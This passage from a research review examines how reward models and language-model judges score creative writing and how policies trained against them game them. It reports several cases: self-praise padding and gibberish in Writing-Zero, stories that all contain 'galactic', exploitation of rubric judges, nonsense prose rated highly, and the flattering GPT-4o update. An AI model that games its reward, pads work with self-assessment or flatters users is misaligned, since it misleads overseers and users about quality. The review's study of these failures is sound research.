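Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed rewards. They also searched for nonsense that one of the models scored highly. Producing the highest-scoring example 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while adding 13.35 × β to the penalty. That is reassuring about strange strings, but it is little evidence about length or style. Their favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they expect that real errors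 are not.

In practice, the penalty may work mainly by slowing training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that its effect on true reward resembled that of stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to choose a stopping point that provably avoids a decline in true reward, but the method requires some knowledge of how wrong the proxy could be.

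Agreement may be a better guide for reward models than for examination scorers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predicted how well reward models chose the best of several outputs. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the judgments reversed, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the others. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 for choosing the best of several outputs and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

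Random reversals may make accuracy look more useful than it is, because they create errors that an accuracy test detects. A reward model that relies on a shortcut may still predict honest comparisons very well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) adds that accuracy on other models' outputs may be misleading because training uses the policy's own outputs. But the predictions didn't consistently improve when Wen and colleagues tested on outputs from the policy's starting model.

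### Six predictions

Given these objections, policies will probably game reward models less crudely than BABEL gamed essay scorers, and careful retraining will probably reduce the gaming. But there is still reason to expect it, because training a model to predict human judgments favors any proxy that helps it do so. This leads to six predictions about learned evaluators of open-ended creative work.

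1. Reward models will overvalue length and ornate style, and policies trained on them will write longer and more elaborately than readers want. The effect should be strongest where agreement is weakest. If experts' ratings of stories correlate with length at 0.3 and a fitted scorer agrees with the experts at 0.5, the rule above gives a correlation of 0.6 between its scores and length. Reward models fitted to comparisons needn't obey the rule exactly. Prompted judges should show a weaker form of the same bias.

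2. Agreement with people on ordinary work will be a poor guide to how well an evaluator resists gaming. Evaluators with similar agreement will differ widely when someone alters the work to exploit them. Agreement should be more informative when the evaluator only chooses among a few outputs than when a policy trains against it for a long time.

3. Evaluators will overrate well-formed nonsense. With modern judges this is more likely to mean polished prose with a contradictory plot or empty imagery than random words. Shuffling scenes or reversing a key event should lower their scores less than it lowers those of expert readers. A judge whose scores fell as far as the experts' would count against this prediction.

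4. A patch will fix the exploit it targets and close relatives, but leave others. The word-count penalty that Gao and colleagues tried had a similarly narrow effect. A policy trained against a patched reward model should therefore move to another proxy, much as PTE candidates moved to new templates.

5. Errors will be uneven across styles, even when average scores look right. In the worked example, a writer whose essays are one standard deviation shorter than others of the same quality loses 0.37 on every essay. Spare, experimental or culturally unfamiliar writing should suffer in the same way if the training judgments contain little of it.

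6. The gap between an evaluator's scores and expert judgment will grow as optimisation continues. Quality should rise at first, though more slowly than the score. It should fall only if training pushes a proxy past the range in which it still goes along with quality, or if the policy learns to trade quality for the proxy directly. Fresh human judgments should slow the growth of the gap, provided that the judges don't share the evaluator's bias.

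## Language-model judges of creative writing compared with expert readers

Testing these predictions on fiction requires expert readers and automatic judges to assess the same work. In an early comparison, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted a standard psychological test of creativity, which scores fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration, into 14 pass-or-fail tests for short stories. Ten creative writing experts applied the tests to 48 stories. Stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass than stories by expert writers.

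The experts agreed moderately on individual tests and strongly on all 14 combined, just as an exam total over ten answers is steadier than the mark for one. Language models of the time applied the same 14 tests but could not reproduce the experts' assessments. A rubric reward depends on a model being able to check written criteria, and these models could not do so reliably.

### Experts, lay readers and models on the same stories

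Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, added lay readers to the comparison. They had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of up to five sentences using three given words, such as stamp, letter and send, and kept 431. The two expert raters were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, not professional writers or editors. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated every story, and 96 members of the public rated 273 of them. The table shows average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

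| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, while the lay readers preferred the AI stories by about 1.2 points and the models preferred them by 1.85. The three models also agreed with each other more closely than the two experts did, but as with the British psychology assignments, this didn't indicate that they agreed with experts.

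Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for measurable features that predicted each group's ratings. The table gives regression coefficients for the two strongest predictors. A positive coefficient means that ratings rose with the feature.

| Feature | Experts | Lay readers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning from other stories on the same three words | 0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
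| Number of different words | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The researchers conclude that experts value diversity and surprise, whereas lay readers and models respond to elaborate language. That would fit the prediction about length and ornate style, but the regression can't establish it. The AI stories used a wider range of words than the human stories and resembled each other more, so both features partly indicate whether a person or an AI wrote a story. The regression doesn't control for authorship, so anything else that experts disliked about AI stories would produce similar coefficients. Running the regression on the human stories alone would be a better test.

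The experts also read all 431 stories, while each lay reader rated about 14, which gave the experts an advantage unrelated to their expertise. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Someone who has read hundreds of these stories will notice the repetition, just as Pearson's raters recognised a template only after seeing it several times. A reward model normally scores one output at a time, so it can't detect when an appealing opening has already appeared in many other outputs.

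### Choosing the better of two texts

In larger tests, a judge picks the better of two texts, and researchers count how often its choice matches a human one. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more votes 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

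Longer stories won 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this step usually picked the longer story. The step corrected only for length, but votes also depend on jokes, timing and an author's reputation.

The trained reward model was much worse at matching other people's judgments. Fein and colleagues tested it on five sets of mostly AI-generated text and edited drafts, which Chakrabarty and colleagues had released for a later study.

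| Test set | Pairs | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 2,480 | 78% |
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 67% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 54% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 48% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47% |

On three of the five sets, the reward model did no better than chance. The researchers note that choosing between edited drafts differs from choosing between whole stories written by people. But most developers would want a reward model for AI-generated text, and this model's 78% accuracy on Reddit stories was a poor guide to its results here.

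Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model on new AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest. They chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues count this as support for the reward model, and the result is probably better than chance. But the advantage is small, given that the highest and lowest of 64 scores would be about 4.7 standard deviations apart if the scores were normally distributed. The stories may have been too alike for readers to have a clear preference.

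In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) used trained annotators instead of votes. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of AI-written texts, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. They removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the texts in each remaining pair should differ only in writing quality. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the texts from 0 to 3. The table shows how often some of the automatic judges agreed with the annotators.

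| Judge | English, all genres | English fiction | Chinese, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 68.7% | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 46.7% | 42.0% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reward model) | 81.8% | 89.6% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues emphasise that the 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, barely above chance, but there were real differences between judges. On 1,200 pairs, a judge choosing at random would rarely score more than three percentage points from 50%, so the choices made by Doubao and Gemini clearly reflected some of the annotators' preferences. OpenAI's o3 scored so far below 50% in Chinese that it must have consistently favoured something the annotators disliked.

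Four reward models that return only a score averaged 52.7%, but the paper reports identical figures for two of them in seven of eight English genres, which looks like a copying error. The 81.8% came from the best of three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, and the three averaged about 65% across both languages. Reasoning doesn't reliably help, since on LitBench it lowered a similar reward model's accuracy to 72%.

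The paper also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres, with one reward model at 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another at 81.8%. Those percentages are what 2 and 9 correct choices out of 11 would give, and a few extreme results are likely when many judges each assess so few poems. The results on English scripts are harder to attribute to chance, because 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. This suggests that the models share a preference the annotators don't have, although this genre also seems to have had only about 23 pairs.

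Length may also have mattered more than the researchers intended. The lengths of the preferred English texts had a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the rejected ones. No matter how the texts were paired, the differences in length within pairs must have had a standard deviation of at least 1,802 − 593, or 1,209, so many pairs can't have been close in length.

### Disagreement among experts

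Disagreement among experts limits a judge's accuracy on pairs of stories, as it does on marks. Suppose that one of two stories really is better and each expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree on 70% of pairs, p is 0.82. A perfect judge would then match a single expert 82% of the time and the majority of three experts 91% of the time. Compared with these figures, 73% is much better than it first appears.

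WritingPreferenceBench kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. The first condition is weak, since three people who scored both texts at random from 0 to 3 would meet it 63% of the time. But the labels can't be mostly noise, because one reward model predicted 82% of the English ones, so noise alone doesn't explain why other judges' accuracy was so close to 50%.

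The calculation above also assumes that one story is better. If two experts like a spare, ambiguous ending and a third finds it irritating, a majority label records the third opinion as an error. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) argues that majority votes can erase meaningful disagreement of this kind, and proposes a more personal measure that draws on individual experts' explanations. This could improve predictions of what a particular reader will like, but it doesn't settle whose taste a reward model should follow when it must give each story a single score.

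### Heilig's tests with literary nonsense

All the texts in these comparisons were attempts at good writing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, instead tested how much nonsense a judge would accept. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report from March 2026, describes his experiments on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions with bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

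The models consistently rated nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One highly rated example begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Like BABEL's essays, it arranges rare words in nearly normal sentences. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's assessment of it.

This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that even modern evaluators will overrate well-formed nonsense. AFP doesn't give the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear, and it doesn't mention any human ratings of the same sentences. The plain text is flat, so a low mark for it would be reasonable, and some readers of experimental poetry might enjoy the strange versions. Asking literary editors to rate both without knowing their origin would show how much of the preference is a mistake.

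Heilig had published details of a similar experiment in August 2025. GPT later labelled some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified it to recognise them. It may instead have learned the phrases from ordinary training data after he published them. Either way, GPT still had the general weakness even though it recognised particular phrases. This is the behaviour the fourth prediction describes for an evaluator with a narrow patch.

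Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment. But he told AFP that he wasn't sure people are very different, since nearly all forms of intelligence have blind spots. The lay readers' preference for the wordier AI stories gives his view some support, although those stories made sense and the two experts didn't share the preference. Shevlin also warned that people could exploit the weakness in settings where humans rarely check a model's work, such as journals that use language models to review submissions.

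### "More creative" and "better"

A judge's answer can depend heavily on a single word in the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* while testing whether training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it rate predictable writing higher when it acts as a judge. Such training tends to make the model's own writing more predictable. If it also biased the model's judgments that way, a model that learned to write more originally would not score higher for it.

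They followed two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave every model two stories and the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". They compared the probabilities the model gave to A and B as the next word, and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. Before the main test, each model had to prefer an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

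| Judge | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose the intact story as "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference optimisation | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference optimisation (final) | 40% | 98% |

Every model passed when asked which story was "better", but only the two base models passed when asked which was "more creative". On "more creative", most of the trained models tended to answer A whichever story came first. The fine-tuned Zephyr model instead chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. It put 99% of its probability on the two answer letters, so the answer format didn't cause the failure.

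Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the fine-tuned Zephyr model treats "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text is good. Semantic-distance scorers have the same weakness. The researchers' second question had mistakenly read "The more better response", so they retested the two fine-tuned models with corrected wording, and both still passed. Putting the "creative" question in each model's training format didn't help.

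A judge that fails on scrambled text may still be useful on real stories, which are never that broken. The trained models did give varied answers on real pairs. But in another check, with "better" as the criterion, no model reliably detected that a story answered a different prompt, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%. A writer could therefore give such a judge the same polished story for every prompt with very little penalty.

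### The feared taste for predictable prose

To measure predictability, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story to a language model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated

surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens and p the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. Lower surprise means a more predictable story. Zephyr's base model wrote stories with an average surprise of 2.105, as measured by OLMo-2's base model, and after fine-tuning the figure was 1.581. That corresponds to a typical probability per token of about 12% before and 21% after. OLMo-2's stories became more predictable too, by 7% to 9%.

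The models' judgments hardly changed between the base and final versions. Each model compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how its choices depended on the difference in surprise between the two stories, holding length fixed. With "better" as the criterion, OLMo-2's base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points on an average pair, and its final model by about 2.8. Zephyr's models leaned slightly the other way. There were only ten writing prompts, so the true change could be somewhat larger, up to about 2.7 points on an average pair and 5 on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

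Length had a larger effect, but its direction varied. When the criterion was "better", doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 12 percentage points with Zephyr's final model and lowered it by about 11 with OLMo-2's. Stories had a 220-token limit, so many of the longest ones probably stopped mid-sentence, and OLMo-2 may have penalised them for being unfinished. When the criterion was "more creative", both families favoured longer stories, and did so more strongly after training than before.

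These results come from small, 7-billion-parameter models in two older families, judging very short stories. Larger judges might have no trouble with the word "creative". Every pair also compared stories from two different stages of training, so a preference for less predictable prose would look much like a preference for the work of better-trained models. The researchers therefore claim only that they did not detect the feared change. Anyone who uses a language-model judge should repeat the scrambled-text check with the exact wording of their own question, which takes only a few minutes.

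### A judge's own style and the author's name

Several studies have found that language models favour writing like their own. As Nik Khah and Bahreini recount, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that models prefer their own output, and Wataoka and colleagues traced this to predictability, finding that model judges gave higher scores than people did to text the models found easy to predict, whoever had written it. In 2026 Tutone and colleagues reported that a model judging creative writing preferred typical AI style to less predictable human stories. This preference may partly explain why Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated AI stories so far above human ones.

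Favouring predictable text isn't always a bias, though. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of Zephyr stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, to test for bias directly. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Making its word choice more random did, but one of the four such stories they examined contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable ones had breaks in logic. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge with the same preference might just be recognising better writing, so a fair test of self-preference needs stories that are unusual but coherent, perhaps by human writers.

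Judges also respond to what they are told about the author. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which readers found the same metaphors more meaningful when told that a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. According to the paper, language models share this preference for human writers. Removing names from the work is an easy precaution for both human and automatic judging.

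Hiding who wrote a story may not be enough with experts, who can often guess. The two experts in the short-story comparison correctly identified 94% of the authors as human or AI, which may have lowered some of their ratings for AI stories. Recognizing AI writing doesn't always lower a rating, since lay readers were right 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories. The experts guessed wrong on roughly 25 stories. If they rated the human stories they mistook for AI about as highly as the other human stories, their preference for human stories probably came from the writing itself.

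## What happens when writing models are trained against a learned judge

A judge that rates finished stories fairly well may still be a poor guide for training, because training changes the stories. OpenAI researchers first measured this effect carefully in 2022, using general instructions rather than fiction. Recent training runs on stories have shown much the same effect.

### The gold reward model of 2022

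Measuring quality throughout a long training run would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used 90% of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored GPT-3's outputs.

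To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting point, they used the average of log(π/π₀), the quantity that the usual training penalty holds down. It is called the KL divergence. If d is its square root, the gold score closely followed one formula when the proxy chose the best of n outputs and another under reinforcement learning:

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

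α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under the first formula peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in this example would come at an n of about 1,400. The researchers chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

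Larger proxy reward models reached a higher peak and declined more slowly. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so a larger proxy only reduced β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with, but it peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

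Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data limits the gain. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible outputs that would suit a given prompt. The second limit exists because M comparisons can cover at most 2M outputs, and training can't do better than find the best of those. Once the policy has moved far enough to use up what the comparisons can teach, moving further risks over-optimisation for no gain.

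They tested the general shape of this formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The formula implies that when data is the limit, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

As in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the judge in both studies is right by definition. The curves therefore show the harm from imitating a judge imperfectly, as the sixth prediction describes, but not the extra harm from imitating a biased one. But in other experiments on the same kind of task, Gao, Schulman and Hilton did see optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

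### Stories that all contain the word "galactic"

The closest test on fiction is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories that would score highly on the reward model Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 stories each, about 100,000 stories in total.

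The reward kept rising, but the stories did not keep improving. On EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a language-model judge marks 96 stories on 22 criteria, the writing model's score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had fallen to 54.8 by the last step. By then almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. A reward model that scores one story at a time can't penalise repetition across stories. The share of the writing model's notes to itself before each story that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from also rose, from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the notes.

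The run is good evidence for the sixth prediction because the reward and the benchmark moved in opposite directions. But the benchmark's judge is itself a language model, and no experts read the stories.

It also offers some support for the predictions about ornate style and well-formed nonsense. In a parallel run, another language model looked for faults in samples of the better-rewarded stories. It reported excessive length three times in the first 45 steps. It also found dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself, and plots whose stakes grew to a cosmic scale. The model's instructions named "length inflation" as a typical fault to look for, which weakens the evidence on length. Average word counts at the start and end of training would show whether the stories got longer.

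### Self-praise and gibberish in Writing-Zero

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports response lengths. It compares two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on mostly Chinese writing tasks. In one run, an ordinary reward model gave each response a single score. In the other, a judge wrote a critique of two responses and scored them against each other, and the model being trained earned +1 or −1 depending on which did better. The table also includes a third model trained only on example answers.

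| Model | Average length of response | Self-explanation within it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single scores | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained on paired comparisons | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Trained on example answers only | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The original table gives no unit. As the data is mostly Chinese, the lengths are probably in characters or tokens, not English words.

Self-explanation here means text added to a piece of writing to describe how well it meets the request. Students rarely try this with an essay scorer, but it works the same way as padding. Self-explanation accounts for about 60% of the difference in length between the two trained models. The rest of the writing was also longer, by about 18%. This supports the first prediction, at least for the ordinary reward model.

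Some of the first model's responses became unreadable gibberish, yet it scored higher than any other model in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark with automatic scoring, at 8.87. Jia and colleagues had also trained a separate reward model as a check and found that it agreed well with people. It gave the first model 2.83, against 3.84 for the model trained on comparisons. The third prediction was that modern judges would overrate polished but contradictory prose. Overrating gibberish is a cruder failure, closer to e-rater's overrating of BABEL's essays.

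The ordinary reward model produced the worse writing model, even though it agreed with human preferences on 64.7% of held-out pairs of creative and cultural writing, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. That fits the second prediction, that agreement on ordinary work is a poor guide to resistance. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the difference.

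Human readers found a much smaller gap between the two methods. For this comparison, Jia and colleagues started both runs from a model that could already follow instructions, which probably made a collapse into gibberish less likely. On 166 prompts, people preferred the model trained on comparisons 28 times and the other model 18 times, and called 120 pairs equal. That difference could easily be due to chance. Readers clearly preferred the model trained on comparisons to its own starting point, by 47 to 13 with 106 ties, so the training improved the writing.

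### Exploiting the judge and exploiting the rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits criteria the output doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish these failures, though it was tested on medical and scientific questions rather than creative ones.

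They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a single judge, then had three stronger models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts must come from the judging, because everything else is identical. At regular checkpoints they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and calculated

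exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject 39 of those credits, the rate is 39%. This estimate is cautious because a credit counts as rejected only when all three models reject it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
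|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the medical policy scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

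This is the closest to a direct measurement of a judge becoming less accurate during training. The widening gap between the judge's total reward and the panel's is stronger evidence than the rising exploitation rate, because the gap covers every criterion. The exploitation rate covers only new credits and would also rise if the policy ran out of real improvements to make, so it isn't enough to prove that the judge became less accurate.

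The results also count somewhat against the second prediction, because the judge that agreed better with the panel before training was much harder to exploit during training. But the two judges differed widely in how well they agreed with the panel, and the prediction is mainly about judges with similar agreement.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 35%, it treated the answer as saying something it hadn't said, and in 29% it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. Judges would probably make more of these mistakes with rubrics for fiction, because a criterion such as "the ending changes the meaning of the opening scene" is harder to check than whether an answer names a drug and its dose.

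A stronger judge did not fix incomplete rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

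The rubrics may be one reason. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts that training will worsen whatever the reward omits, and here brevity declined most. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not test the cause. Training on the same rubrics with more weight on what to avoid could test it.

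### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes.

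The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so a reward based on their approval will also favour agreement. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

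Tests before release did not reveal the problem. Automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

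The sixth prediction holds only if fresh human judgments don't share the evaluator's bias. In this case, the human judgments were probably a source of that bias. Many real users provided them, but each user pressed a button just after reading a single reply and had little reason to consider whether steady agreement was good for them. A writing app trained on readers' immediate reactions might similarly learn to produce striking openings at the expense of everything that follows.

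OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures. Retraining the model without that reward and leaving everything else the same would isolate its effect.

### Learned rewards that improved the writing

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) avoided some of these problems by choosing their training data carefully. They used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited to remove clichés, overwrought description and needless explanation. The two versions of each paragraph had much the same content, so differences in plot or subject couldn't explain why one was better. The writers also scored both versions from 1 to 10.

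Their best reward model averaged 74.3% accuracy across five sets of writing comparisons, compared with 40.9% for unaided GPT-4o. Part of the advantage came from detecting AI text. The reward model scored 99.8% on the set that pairs human writing with AI imitations, but a commercial AI detector scored 100% on it without judging quality. Leaving that set out lowers the reward model's average to about 68%. The model still did much better on edited AI drafts (73%) and short stories (81%) than the reward model trained on Reddit votes, which had been no better than chance on either.

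The researchers then had a language model write first drafts of 100 pieces of fiction, non-fiction and marketing, along with 20 edited versions of each, and used the reward model to pick the best edit. Nine professional writers ranked this edit against the first draft and a randomly chosen edit, with three writers judging each set.

| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edit with the highest reward | 1.58 |
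| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The comparison understates the reward model's contribution, because the random choice excluded any edit the model had scored below the first draft. Larger score gaps were also more reliable. A single expert preferred the higher-scoring version 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

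This is good evidence that a learned reward can reflect what professional writers value. It also supports the second prediction's claim that agreement is more informative when an evaluator only chooses among a few outputs. Choosing the best of 20 gives a KL divergence of about 2, far less than the 10 that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reached. Neither the editing model nor any other policy was trained against this reward model, so the study can't show whether its scores would still match what writers value after such training.

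In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against a judge that writes an analysis of two continuations of a story before choosing one. The judge's choices matched those of professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 labelled pairs. An ordinary reward model built from the same 32-billion-parameter network matched them on 54.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4, without special training, on 62.0%.

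The researchers used the judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model to write stories, and people compared the results on 300 new prompts.

| Trained story model compared with | Preferred the trained model | Tie | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained on an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

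A further comparison isolates the judge's effect better than *Writing-Zero* does. Li and colleagues trained another version of their model with the same algorithm but a different reward model, and people preferred the original version's stories 62.7% of the time. The judge that agreed more with experts therefore produced the better writer, the opposite of what Jia and colleagues found. Agreement may matter most when the alternative judge is as weak as this one, which agreed with experts 54.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

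The paper calls the people who compared the finished stories "annotators", so they may not have been screenwriters. That matters because the lay readers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study liked the wordier AI stories that experts disliked. The paper also describes the judge's training preferences as screenwriters' choices in one place and as language models' judgments in another. The win rates are only for finished models, so they don't show whether quality had peaked and begun to fall during training.

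### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' main purpose was to prevent the decline they had measured. In their method, every five training steps a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs, with labels showing which ones scored above average. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to encourage and can add one to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checks every new output against the list, and the reward becomes

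reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the output triggers)

Penalties that the policy no longer triggers drop off the list. The researchers tested the method on stories and on replies to people seeking counselling. Scores on the counselling benchmark range from 1 to 6.

| Training | Stories, best score | Stories, step 200 | Counselling, best score | Counselling, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
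| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

With penalties, the score on the story benchmark stayed close to its peak. The reward model gave these stories lower scores, averaging 10.93 near the end of training, compared with 12.19 for the other policy's stories. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that readers would prefer the other policy's stories about 78% of the time.

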